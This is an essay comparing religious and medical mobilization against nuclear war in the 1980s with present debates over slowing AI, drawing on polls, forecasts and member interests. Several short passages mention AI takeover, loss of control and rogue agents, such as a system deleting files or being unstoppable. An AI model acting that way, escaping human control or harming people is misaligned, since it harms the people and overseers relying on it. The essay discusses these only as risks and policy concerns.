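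A danger shared by everyone can also be harder to organize against, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. People benefit when a shared harm is prevented whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Churches and medical societies can partly avoid this problem because their members already pay dues and attend meetings for other reasons.

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson (1992) distinguished consensus movements from conflict movements. A consensus movement has wide public support for its goal and little or no organized opposition. A conflict movement has the support of a minority or a slim majority and faces organized opposition. Their example of a consensus movement was the campaign against drunk driving. Such a movement can borrow meeting halls, mailing lists and volunteers from churches, clubs and even government agencies,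 because hardly anyone objects.

Preventing nuclear war was a consensus goal in this sense. The freeze fit neither category, because most of the public supported it but the president and many well-organized groups opposed it. A medical society could therefore endorse prevention at little risk but face opposition as soon as it backed a specific policy.

Consensus also has critics. John Lofland (1989) studied the American towns that paired themselves with Soviet ones in the 1980s and called the result "derailed dissent". The pairings offended few people partly because they involved no demands on the governments that owned the missiles.

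### Severity, likelihood and remedy

Asking whether something is dangerous can raise at least three questions: whether it would be a catastrophe, how likely it is, and what people should do about it. A person can be certain that nuclear war would be horrific, think it unlikely, and want more missiles to keep it unlikely.

Americans largely agreed on how severe a nuclear war would be. In *The Public Mood*, Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble (1984) reported that 89 percent thought an all-out nuclear war would have no winner and would completely destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union. President Reagan said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. A few officials thought the country could survive an attack, but they were unusual enough to make news.

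People agreed much less about how likely nuclear war was. Yankelovich and Doble found that 38 percent of Americans, and half of those under 30, thought an all-out nuclear war was likely within ten years. Nobody could settle the question from past cases, because two nuclear-armed countries had never fought such a war. Any estimate also depended on a view of deterrence, and both the bishops and the strategists disagreed among themselves about that.

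### How firm was support for the freeze?

Support for the freeze in polls varied widely with the conditions attached. A Gallup poll cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982) found that more than three-quarters of Americans wanted both countries to halve their arsenals, which goes well beyond a freeze. In May 1982 The New York Times and CBS News found 72 percent in favor of a freeze. Support fell to about 30 percent if the Soviet Union would end up somewhat stronger, and further if either side could cheat without detection.

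The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, used this pattern to argue against the freeze. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after the November referendums, conceded that the idea appealed to voters. But it said two decades of surveys showed consistent opposition to any agreement that left the United States inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves.

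These answers are consistent, because Forsberg's proposal applied to both countries and required verification. People who rejected a one-sided or uncheckable freeze were rejecting something she hadn't proposed. Campaigners and their opponents disagreed about whether a real freeze would meet the voters' conditions. The Texas Observer (1982) argued that American intelligence on Soviet weapons plants was already very detailed and that much of a freeze could be verified. It also pointed out that testing, production and deployment would each need different methods. Satellites can count missile silos fairly well, but it is harder to tell from above what a factory is making.

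Reagan disputed the condition about equality. In remarks printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, he said the Soviet Union was so far ahead that freezing first would weaken the American case for reductions. A congregation that voted for the freeze therefore also implicitly took a position on the military balance and on how much satellites could detect.

In August 1982 the House was almost evenly split over a resolution for an immediate negotiated freeze. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), members replaced it with a freeze that would begin only after the United States and the Soviet Union had sharply reduced their forces to equal levels, which was close to what Reagan wanted. The original lost by two votes, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, broadcast that autumn. Because both versions contained the word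 "freeze", a member of Congress could vote for either and tell a church group back home that he supported a freeze.

Reagan also attacked the campaign's origins, saying there was "no question about foreign agents" who had helped instigate some of the large demonstrations. Forsberg replied that he had alleged only an attempt at infiltration, and that his main source seemed to be a Reader's Digest article. A Yankelovich poll for TIME after the November votes found that only 32 percent of Americans saw the freeze as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June. Another 54 percent thought it mostly involved people who had often joined protests before. Bishops and internists were valuable to the campaign partly because hardly anyone thought of them as habitual protesters.

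### Quarrels among people who wanted disarmament

Even activists disagreed with each other about the remedy. Robert Benford's *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993) draws on fieldwork among peace groups in Austin, Texas. It sorts their arguments into disputes over the cause of the danger, what to do about it, and how to present it to the public.

Groups wanted different remedies depending on what they blamed for the arms race. Someone who blamed the weapons could stop campaigning once the two governments signed a treaty, but someone who blamed capitalism or American foreign policy would see the treaty as a small step at best. People who agreed on nearly everything else still argued about how to present their case, because a message that pleased committed activists could put off the church members they hoped to recruit.

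Benford found that these quarrels did some damage but also had benefits, such as letting groups specialize in different work. A mixed movement may need several groups, since a Methodist retiree and a radical student are unlikely to feel at home in the same one.

Reagan and most of the general public agreed that nuclear war would be terrible. That is better evidence of a shared view than the lack of argument about it among Austin's activists, because people who doubted it were unlikely to become activists.

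### Would AI cause a catastrophe?

Some forecasters have estimated the risks from both AI and nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for specialists in each danger and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The table gives their median estimates up to 2100, from the institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

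| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.07% |

Specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at twice the superforecasters' estimate, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at almost six times their estimate. This supports the usual view that AI risk is more contested. For extinction, though, the ratio was between seven and eight for both technologies, so the two groups disagreed about as much over whether nuclear weapons could kill everyone as over whether AI could. The tournament probably attracted a disproportionate number of specialists who were already worried, and the forecasts are four years old, which is a long time in AI.

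AI researchers also disagree among themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave it at least a 10 percent chance.

More discussion doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who had thought carefully about the subject. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. They spent weeks considering each other's arguments but hardly changed their estimates. Their views about the next thousand years were much closer, which suggests that they differed mainly over how soon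 AI might become powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe and how well people would adapt.

Forecasts of the technology itself have also diverged. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Three months later, Amodei warned that AI might be able to direct an internet-wide takeover within six to twelve months. The two predictions concern different abilities and could both be right, but a bishop who asks an expert how urgent the matter is could be given either prediction.

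Severity is harder to separate from likelihood for AI than for nuclear war. People can discuss the effects of "an all-out nuclear war" without saying how probable it is. "Loss of control" might mean a system that deletes a company's files or one that nobody on earth can stop. Few people would deny that the second could be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether anyone will build such a system and whether it would act against people. Two doctors who disagree about "AI risk" may be imagining different events, which was much less likely when both were discussing a missile attack on Boston.

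### What Americans think about AI

Americans are nevertheless worried. When Quinnipiac University asked in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 73 percent of respondents were either very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In another poll that month, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*).

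It is hard to call the danger too abstract for ordinary people when 73 percent of them say it concerns them. But the poll measured people's concern rather than how likely they think the danger is, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could sensibly be somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" in the question also make it easier to agree. The poll came soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the concern may fade.

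They agree less about how the harm would happen. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing it. A church that speaks about misuse therefore addresses the more common fear.

Most people also want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result, 63 percent, from a February survey that also offered "not sure" as an answer. Most people therefore already held this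 view months before the warnings of September.

Concern is greater among Democrats but exists in both parties. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said so. The gap was similar in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A pastor with a politically mixed congregation can probably raise the subject without seeming to campaign for either party.

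### Slowing down, and who benefits

Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The total, 77 percent, happens to be the share of Americans who supported a mutual nuclear freeze in the early 1980s.

But the proposals for slowing AI differ widely. After the calls from laboratory leaders in September, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the leading companies and lets the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to halt advanced AI development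 until a new federal regulator sets safety rules, and to ban superintelligence altogether. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with their proposal in a Data for Progress poll. Voters could support both plans in polls, but Congress would have to choose between them.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped the rules to serve itself. The charge has some basis, because a rich company can afford audits and delays that might ruin a smaller rival. But the plan targets the leading laboratories, so Anthropic would also have to wait and might have to abandon a training run. Sacks's charge also leaves open whether a 60-day wait would make anyone safer, just as Reagan's remarks about foreign agents had no bearing on whether a freeze would work. It may still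 persuade people, since 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Churches and doctors who support a slower pace will need reasons that don't depend on trusting Amodei.

Trump's own objection is that China would gain an advantage, which closely resembles Reagan's argument about the Soviet Union but so far seems to have persuaded fewer people. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But those voters could choose care and still expect the United States to lead, whereas people answering the 1982 poll had to assume that the Soviet Union would come out stronger. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent of Americans consider it extremely or very important for their country to lead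 the world in AI. If they had to assume that slowing down meant losing that lead, support for a slower pace would probably fall, though perhaps not as far as support for the freeze did.

A slowdown that bound both countries would also need verification. Large data centers are easy to spot, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the computers inside were doing, and a finished model, unlike a missile, can be copied. In this respect the AI remedy may be harder to defend than the freeze, which at least dealt with objects that satellites could count.

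Churches and medical societies could avoid much of this dispute by supporting a narrower goal, such as independent safety standards for AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require companies to meet such standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. That is close to a consensus goal, much as preventing nuclear war was when the American College of Physicians endorsed it without mentioning the freeze. Support for any particular standard might be less durable. In the TIME poll, the share of Americans who thought the country already had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71 to 59 percent in the weeks after October 1982.

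## What members stood to lose

People sometimes stop supporting a goal when they stand to lose something by it, and most churchgoers and doctors stood to lose very little by opposing nuclear war. Member interests are the income, jobs, savings, tools and standing that an institution's members could lose if it takes a position. A cardiologist could vote for the American College of Physicians' paper in 1982 and see the same patients the next morning, with the same instruments and for the same fees. A Methodist teacher who wanted a nuclear freeze kept her job, savings and daily routine. On this account, churches and medical societies could take up nuclear war because so few of their members had such interests at stake.

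The claim is about what most members stood to lose directly. Some members still stood to lose a great deal, and institutions faced losses of their own.

### Divided congregations and lost donors

Many Catholic bishops worried that their letter would divide their people. Kenneth Untener, the bishop of Saginaw, Michigan, tested it by distributing 18,000 copies to Catholics, Lutherans and 200 other churches. Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982) quotes his report that "alienated Catholics" saw the letter as a possible call back to "a church they are proud of". Local clergy overwhelmingly liked it too. Speaking out may have strengthened the church in Saginaw. But Untener was judging his own project, and Saginaw's factories made car parts, so its Catholics probably had few weapons jobs to lose.

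Catholics in the armed forces had more reason to worry. The bishops told them to refuse any order to deliberately kill civilians, and an officer who said he would refuse could lose his career. Hospitals that turned down the Pentagon's request for beds gave up little, because the payments would have come only in a war. Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle risked prosecution by withholding half his income tax as an antinuclear protest, according to Time's *U.S. bishops tackle El Salvador, nukes, poverty and abortion*. He chose that risk for himself, whereas a bishop in Texas asked his neighbors to give up their jobs.

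### One resignation in Amarillo

The Pantex plant, 17 miles northeast of Amarillo, did the final assembly of every American nuclear weapon. Holley (1982), in *How Much Is Enough?*, reported that it had 2,500 workers and an annual budget of $90 million, which made it the largest industrial employer in the Texas Panhandle. It was a bad time to look for another job, since national unemployment reached 9.8 percent in July 1982 and two other plants in the area were about to close.

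Leroy Matthiesen spent about ten years as pastor of a church near the plant's entrance before he became bishop of Amarillo in 1980. In August 1981 President Reagan decided to produce the neutron bomb, a weapon meant to kill with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. Matthiesen wrote a short statement against the decision, and The Texas Observer (1981) printed it in full. In it he urged the people who made and stored the bombs to think about their work, "to resign from such activities" and to look for peaceful jobs.

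He had prepared the statement in case reporters asked for it. Terry Goodman, an editor at the diocesan newspaper, leaked it to a friend in the Amarillo press. Her report for a Catholic news service, preserved in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1981), said he had urged Catholic employees to "consider resigning". His statement was more strongly worded and appealed to everyone at the plant, not only Catholics.

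Matthiesen was blunter in an interview with The Texas Observer. He said he would feel bound to tell a Catholic who worked in an abortion clinic that she couldn't consider herself a practicing Catholic. "What's the difference?" he asked. "Both are taking life." But he also saw "some validity" in the argument that the neutron bomb would deter an attack, and the comparison with abortion leaves no room for that argument. If a country may keep a deterrent for the time being, presumably somebody may assemble it. In their national letter of 1983, which accepted deterrence under conditions, the bishops were much more careful with defense workers. They said they didn't pretend to have clear answers to many of the choices those workers faced, and asked Catholic communities to support those who decided to leave.

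*Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, a study based partly on local interviews, reports that only one worker resigned. Critics accused Matthiesen of being a Russian spy. The local United Way, which distributes donations to charities, cut off its $61,000 annual grant to Catholic Family Services, and *Time* attributed this directly to the bishop's campaign. The charity and the families it helped bore the loss, although they had not written the statement.

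Matthiesen himself lost fairly little. He had known that his stance would be unpopular in a conservative and patriotic area, but the first few letters he received supported him, and he remained bishop until he retired in 1997. Schaeffer (1999), in *A Tale of Two Bishops*, found that many people in Amarillo were proud of his national fame, though others had disliked his stand. Matthiesen said in September 1981 that he had largely achieved his aim of making people think about the issue.

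Only one of some 2,400 workers resigned, but most of those workers were probably not Catholic. Schaeffer put Catholics at 12 percent of the diocese's population in 1999. If their share at the plant in 1981 was similar, Matthiesen had about 290 Catholics there to persuade. One in 290 is still very few, particularly since their own bishop had told reporters that he couldn't distinguish their work from work in an abortion clinic.

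People near Pantex had several reasons to leave the plant alone, the most obvious being pay. Salaries there were high, and librarians in the nearby town of Panhandle estimated in 2017 that more than half of its families had a parent who worked at the plant. Some people also took a quiet pride in living in what they believed was one of the Soviet Union's top ten targets. Others expected the world to end in fire whatever anyone did at Pantex.

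Living close to the danger may also make people less concerned about it, even if their jobs don't depend on it. The novelist Grace Mojtabai moved from New York to Amarillo in 1982, after reading about Matthiesen, to write a book about the town and the bomb. She had no job at the plant, but she found that she thought about the bomb less in Amarillo than she had in New York, which she attributed to seeing the same things every day.

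Saginaw and Amarillo are close to a natural experiment, with the same church and the same teaching but very different local economies. The comparison is flawed, though, because Untener asked people to read a letter, while Matthiesen asked weapons plant workers to quit. It would be fairer if Matthiesen had asked Amarillo's Catholics only to support the freeze. Even that would have threatened the plant's main business, since its workers were assembling at least three weapons a day.

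### Farmers, ranchers and the missile

People in the Panhandle did oppose nuclear projects that threatened their own property. The Air Force was considering the area as a base for the MX, a new long-range missile. By Matthiesen's account, the system would have taken 149,000 acres of farmland and displaced 1,400 families. Every witness at the local hearings opposed it, but Matthiesen noticed that "nobody raised the moral issue".

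Something similar happened in the 1990s, when Pantex was a candidate for new plutonium processing work. Amarillo's economic development corporation spent $350,000 trying to attract it, and supporters promised that the plant's annual payroll of $115 million could double or triple. Bill O'Brien, a wealthy cattleman and a friend of Matthiesen, organized opposition with help from the farming industry. Doris and Philip Smith, whose farm bordered the plant, campaigned to protect the water supply. In 1998 the government gave the work to a site in South Carolina.

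The Smiths also had moral objections to Pantex, which Doris called "the propagation of death", but the campaign was about contamination. People acted to protect their own interests, and they won. The plutonium work went elsewhere, while Pantex went on handling nuclear weapons.

### The union at the bomb plant

Pantex workers were willing to confront their employer. In 2015 the plant's operator demanded large concessions on health care, and more than 500 members of Local 1255 of the International Association of Machinists (IAM) joined other unions in the plant's first strike in 40 years. IAM's *Texas Contractor Wants to Gut Health Care for Nuclear Weapons Workers* reports that nearly nine in ten workers voted to strike. The picket signs read "1,346+ sick, dead, or dying". The figure was the number of employees who had applied for compensation under a federal program for nuclear workers.

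The strikers still said they enjoyed their jobs and were proud of their part in national security. At a public meeting on workers' illnesses in 2000, Franck George, the head of the plant's main union, had called the work on nuclear weapons "a good thing", because without national security "we lose our freedom". A machinist named Brenda Britten said at the same meeting that Pantex had tried many ways to fire her after she became ill, but even she hoped people would remember those who had died to preserve the world's freedom.

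These people had good reason to resent Pantex, so wages alone don't easily explain their loyalty to its mission. Many seem to have believed in deterrence, as Novak did. Their jobs also gave them standing as defenders of the country, and a bishop who calls the work sinful takes that standing away even from someone who could easily find another job. But George and the strikers were speaking long after the freeze, when much of the work at Pantex was taking weapons apart, which may have made it easier to be proud of the plant.

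The Machinists' national leadership had been far less comfortable with the arms race. William Winpisinger, the union's president from 1977 to 1989, campaigned for disarmament and wanted the government to help weapons plants convert to civilian work. He represented airline mechanics and other civilian workers as well as people in defense plants, so he could take a position that a local leader in a weapons town probably couldn't. His demand for conversion also addressed how workers would pay their bills after leaving weapons work, a problem Matthiesen's appeal had left to each of them.

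### Doctors and tobacco

Medicine is a better test of whether a clear duty is enough to make an organization act, because tobacco fit the profession's mission even more closely than nuclear war did. Doctors saw the patients, could do little for most people with lung cancer, and could prevent many cases by persuading people not to smoke. Unlike with nuclear war, they didn't have to predict how Soviet leaders would behave. If the prevention ethic reliably moved medical associations to act, the American Medical Association (AMA) should have acted early.

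In December 1959 the editor of the American Medical Association's journal wrote that research linking smoking to lung cancer was insufficient, according to *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, a University of Alabama archive that is critical of the association's record. The Royal College of Physicians in London reviewed much the same evidence and concluded in 1962 that smoking caused lung cancer. The U.S. surgeon general agreed in January 1964.

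That February the Federal Trade Commission was considering warning labels for cigarettes. F. J. L. Blasingame, the AMA's executive vice president, told the commission in a letter not to expect much from them, because the dangers of excessive smoking had been "well-publicized for more than ten years" and were common knowledge. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects old arguments against regulation, reproduces the letter and notes that the AMA had recently received a $10 million research grant from the tobacco industry. A little over four years earlier, the editor of the AMA's journal had called the evidence insufficient, an opposite claim that also supported doing nothing.

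The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society (1997) puts the collaboration's funding at $18 million, from six tobacco companies over 14 years. It argues that the companies needed the AMA's credibility to persuade the public that the science was still in dispute. Nearly a third of the AMA's grants (247 of 795) went to members of its own research committee or to their institutions, according to the Center's *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All*. Influential doctors therefore had a stake in keeping the money coming. The figure doesn't prove favoritism, because a committee of leading researchers will naturally come from the places that do the most research.

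The grant can't have caused the 1959 editorial, which came several years earlier. Many doctors smoked and perhaps didn't want to believe the evidence. The AMA was also fighting the creation of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, and critics have long suspected that it wanted the votes of congressmen from tobacco states. If they are right, the AMA still put interest before duty, but the interest was doctors' independence and incomes rather than research grants.

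The money did not keep the AMA silent permanently. The research program ended in 1978 with an AMA report that newspapers covered under headlines about cigarettes damaging the heart. The AMA's *Telescoping 50 years* describes the association's work against smoking since 1964 as "considerable", and by the fiftieth anniversary of the surgeon general's report the AMA was asking for tougher regulation of the industry. The association did eventually act on its duty to prevent disease, but people were dying from smoking in the meantime.

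In December 1981 the AMA promised to teach the public about the medical effects of nuclear war, after the first proposals for a freeze but well before the freeze campaign peaked. Nuclear war was further from its members' expertise than smoking, yet the AMA acted on it faster. The simplest explanation is that the AMA had almost nothing to lose by passing the nuclear resolution. The two cases also differ in other ways. For example, promising to educate the public about nuclear war was a smaller commitment than supporting tobacco regulation. Still, tobacco is strong evidence that a medical association can fail to act in time even when its duty is clear and central.

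### What doctors and churches have at stake in AI

Doctors had no professional use for nuclear weapons, but most now use AI at work. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 81 percent said they did, compared with 38 percent in 2023. Many use it to draft notes or summarize records, so they would notice its loss that same evening. About seven in ten general hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, according to federal survey data. A hospital that has bought such a system, trained its staff and reorganized its work around it has a financial reason to oppose anything that might take it away.

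Clergy have less to lose. A pastor may use a chatbot to draft a newsletter or translate a sermon, but a parish could manage without chatbots. Catholic priests also have unusual job security, because the church doesn't allow a machine to say Mass or hear confessions. But their parishes depend on donations. If AI puts many parishioners out of work, donations will shrink just as more families need help.

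Savings are a less visible interest. Churches run pension funds for retired ministers, and hospitals and religious universities have endowments. Many of these funds track the whole stock market, and by late 2025 seven large technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A retired pastor may therefore depend on AI companies without having chosen to invest in them. In the 1980s, defense contractors made up a smaller share of the market. The Catholic bishops' new investment guidelines address the conduct of individual companies, but a fund that sells its shares in one AI company will often still own several others.

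Construction workers and electricians are building AI data centers, often in places that are glad of the work, as Amarillo was. A pastor in such a place may have to preach about AI to people who are paid to expand it. Engineers at the leading AI companies are in the position closest to that of the Pantex workers, and some of them live in Oscar Cantú's diocese of San José. These engineers can probably find other jobs much more easily than an assembler in Amarillo could in 1982. Pantex workers don't seem to have issued anything like the frontier employees' statement on pacing AI development. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and several of the AI companies' chief executives also wanted a slowdown.

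### Interests that favor restraint

Member interests don't all work against limits on AI. The table gives the direction in which each is likely to push.

| Interest | Limits it gives members a reason to oppose | Limits it gives members a reason to support |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical tools | Rules that remove or delay useful software | Tests of accuracy and protection of patients' data |
| Doctors' jobs and authority | Few | Rules that keep a physician in charge |
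| Hospital contracts | Sudden bans and expensive audits | Liability for companies whose products fail |
| Parishioners' office jobs | Few | Slower adoption by employers, and help for people laid off |
| Construction jobs | Limits on new data centers | Few |
| Pensions and endowments | Anything that lowers technology share prices | Measures against a disaster that would ruin the whole economy |

Fear of replacement is probably the strongest interest favoring restraint. It helps explain why the AMA wants doctors to keep control of clinical AI, and why the American bishops' program gives workers so much attention. Institutions whose members fear replacement may well support strict regulation. This gives the case for restraining AI an advantage that the case against nuclear weapons lacked, since most people had no personal grievance against the weapons industry.

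But these members would mostly be in the position of the farmers who opposed the MX. A law that required a doctor's signature on every diagnosis would protect doctors' jobs without making it any harder to design a virus. A generous program for laid-off clerks could even make it easier for companies to build more powerful systems, because fewer people would object. Only the interest in pensions bears directly on catastrophe, since moving savings from one company to another can't protect them if the whole economy collapses. Members are also less likely to notice this interest than any other, and in most years fund managers will worry more about share prices.

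An alliance between worried workers and people concerned about catastrophe could still be useful. Outside testing and government access to AI companies, for example, would help both groups. But lawmakers might satisfy the workers first, as the government satisfied Amarillo's farmers by sending the plutonium elsewhere, and the workers, who are the larger group, might then stop campaigning.

### Keeping the tools and stopping the frontier

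A halt to more powerful AI systems need not take existing tools away from anyone. Forsberg's freeze would have left both countries with the weapons they already had, and a freeze on frontier development could let a hospital keep the software that writes its notes. Even people in the affected industry may lose less than they expect. Long after the Cold War, when the Pantex plant mainly maintained and dismantled weapons, it employed over 3,300 people, more than in 1981.

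The distinction protects some interests better than others. A doctor who is happy with her current software would lose nothing at first under a freeze, though she might later miss out on a better version, and some of her patients might miss out on a better diagnosis. Investors would lose immediately, because today's share prices depend on how much people expect AI companies to earn from future systems, and the fall in prices could reduce the doctor's pension. Builders would lose contracts for data centers that companies no longer needed.

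It isn't clear that members distinguish between halting more powerful AI systems and losing the software they already use. BMJ Group's headline about the 2023 moratorium blurred the distinction, and Richard Armitage presumably reassured doctors that his group wasn't against all AI because he expected some of them to miss it. A survey could measure how much this matters by asking doctors who use AI whether they support a halt to more powerful systems, after telling half of them that they would keep their current software.

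## Why the same teachings produced little action before 1980

Churches and medical institutions did far less to oppose nuclear war in 1955 than in 1982, even though most churchgoers and doctors had as little to lose by opposing it. Just-war doctrine, the duty to look after creation, the duty to prevent disease and the photographs from Hiroshima were all available by the mid-1950s. Because the mission fit was already there, it can't by itself explain the surge in action in the early 1980s.

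A 1954 speech shows how little the ideas achieved alone. On September 30, Pius XII (1954) told the World Medical Association that using a weapon is immoral if its harm entirely escapes human control, and that nothing could permit annihilating all human life within its range. According to The Press' *Pope's Warning On Atom Warfare* (1954), he also told the 450 doctors present that he would rather they took no part in developing such weapons, because a doctor's duty was "to bring succour and cure, not to do wrong and kill". The speech gave churches a moral rule and doctors a professional reason to act, but neither group in the United States built a campaign on them, and American medicine was preparing for a nuclear war.

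### Doctors and civil defense

Some physicians had helped to build the bomb. *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) recounts that doctors in the Manhattan Project studied the effects of plutonium, sometimes unethically, and warned officers before the first test that the weather could carry radioactive material to American civilians.

Most doctors stayed neutral after World War II, according to *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a 1985 social history in the AMA's journal. Their professional organizations helped the government plan for casualties, and only a minority resisted. The AMA had a committee on the subject from 1945. In *Public Health Aspects of Civil Defense* (November 1953), Cameron, a federal public health doctor, treated an attack largely as a matter of clean water, sewage, food inspection and rat control. Cameron's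 condition was that the military stop enough of the attack to keep the job "manageable".

In his address *Preparedness and Survival*, Surgeon General Burney (1958) told health workers that they had "the duty to protect, insofar as possible, 175 million Americans". He suggested that they might plan more realistically if they disregarded the picture of total war for a moment. In 1982, the American College of Physicians started from the same duty to protect life but concluded that only prevention made sense. Burney's conclusion was reasonable if planning could save many people, and officials thought it could. *Fear of Fallout*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy expected an attack to kill 50 million Americans but thought civil defense could cut radiation casualties from 25 percent to 3 percent.

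Even Hiroshima could serve as an argument for preparing for nuclear attack. *The American Community Looks at Civil Defense*, an article in New York State's medical journal from the early 1960s, describes aid stations there that each cared for 2,000 to 4,000 people in two weeks with one or two doctors. That is 1,000 to 4,000 patients per doctor, a range that includes PSR's estimate of 1,700 for Boston. PSR took its figure as proof that medicine would be useless, while the New York article treated the Hiroshima figures as a sign of poor organization and suggested that with better planning each doctor could handle five to ten times as many patients. They were using different standards of care, since the aid stations offered little more than first aid. The article also said that doctors were uniquely placed to correct the public's pessimism about civil defense. Twenty years later, Lown and his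 colleagues wanted doctors to use the same public trust to persuade people that they were too optimistic.

By 1968 the planners accepted most of PSR's premises. In *The Role of Medicine for Emergency Preparedness*, a federal manual prepared with the AMA, Jackson and Kennemer (1968) conceded that long-range missiles left too little warning to evacuate cities, as the previous plan required. They wrote that a third or more of the population might become casualties, that doctors would die in especially large numbers because they were concentrated in cities, and that no outside help would come after a nationwide attack. They nevertheless told each community to prepare to survive on its own for at least 30 days. The government had already stored about 2,600 packaged hospitals with 200 beds each.

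So the facts about casualties didn't force doctors to campaign for prevention, because a planner could accept those facts and still argue that war might come whatever doctors said. The College's 1982 paper, best known for demanding prevention, also urged medical professionals to learn to treat blast, radiation and burn injuries. Nuclear war fit medicine's mission throughout these decades, but that mission could lead a doctor into either civil defense or the peace movement.

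### PSR's first rise and decline

In *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR)*, Alexander (2013) says American medicine was silent on nuclear issues before 1961. He was Lown's cardiology fellow at the time and remembers colleagues saying the subject was political and best left to experts. The AMA was mainly fighting "socialized" medicine. Alexander is right that the profession did not protest, but it did speak about civil defense.

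Philip Noel-Baker, the British campaigner whose talk led to PSR's founding, spoke mainly about fallout from weapons tests. Researchers were finding radioactive strontium-90 in children's teeth, and parents wanted to know what it would do. Fallout was much easier to grasp than a future war because it was already in the milk. PSR grew from a few Boston doctors to several hundred members across the country, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. Lee and colleagues credit PSR and a survey of baby teeth in St. Louis with some influence on President Kennedy's decision.

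The treaty dealt with the fallout but not the missiles. By the late 1960s, Alexander says, Vietnam, détente (the easing of tension with Moscow) and problems at home seemed more important to many members, and one doctor, Richard Feinbloom, kept the organization alive by maintaining its nonprofit status. The social history also dates the decline to the Vietnam War. If the prevention ethic had been driving PSR, its members should have become more active in these years, because the arsenals were still growing and there was still no treatment for their victims.

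Helen Caldicott and others began reviving the group in 1978, with help from founders such as Victor Sidel. IPPNW followed and eventually reached 135,000 clinicians, according to *Global Environmental Change*.

### Catholic teaching before 1980

Popes began warning about nuclear weapons before any existed. In February 1943, Pius XII told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that misuse of nuclear energy could be catastrophic "for the whole planet", according to The Catholic Sun (2017). Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reports that he later ruled out wars to punish an offense or recover territory because modern weapons had become so destructive, though he still allowed self-defense.

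John XXIII went further in his 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), writing that nuclear weapons "must be banned" and that all sides should reduce their stockpiles simultaneously under an effective system of mutual control. He also worried that a war might start by accident. Randall Forsberg asked for much less when she proposed a freeze in 1980, but she also wanted both sides to act and each to be able to check on the other.

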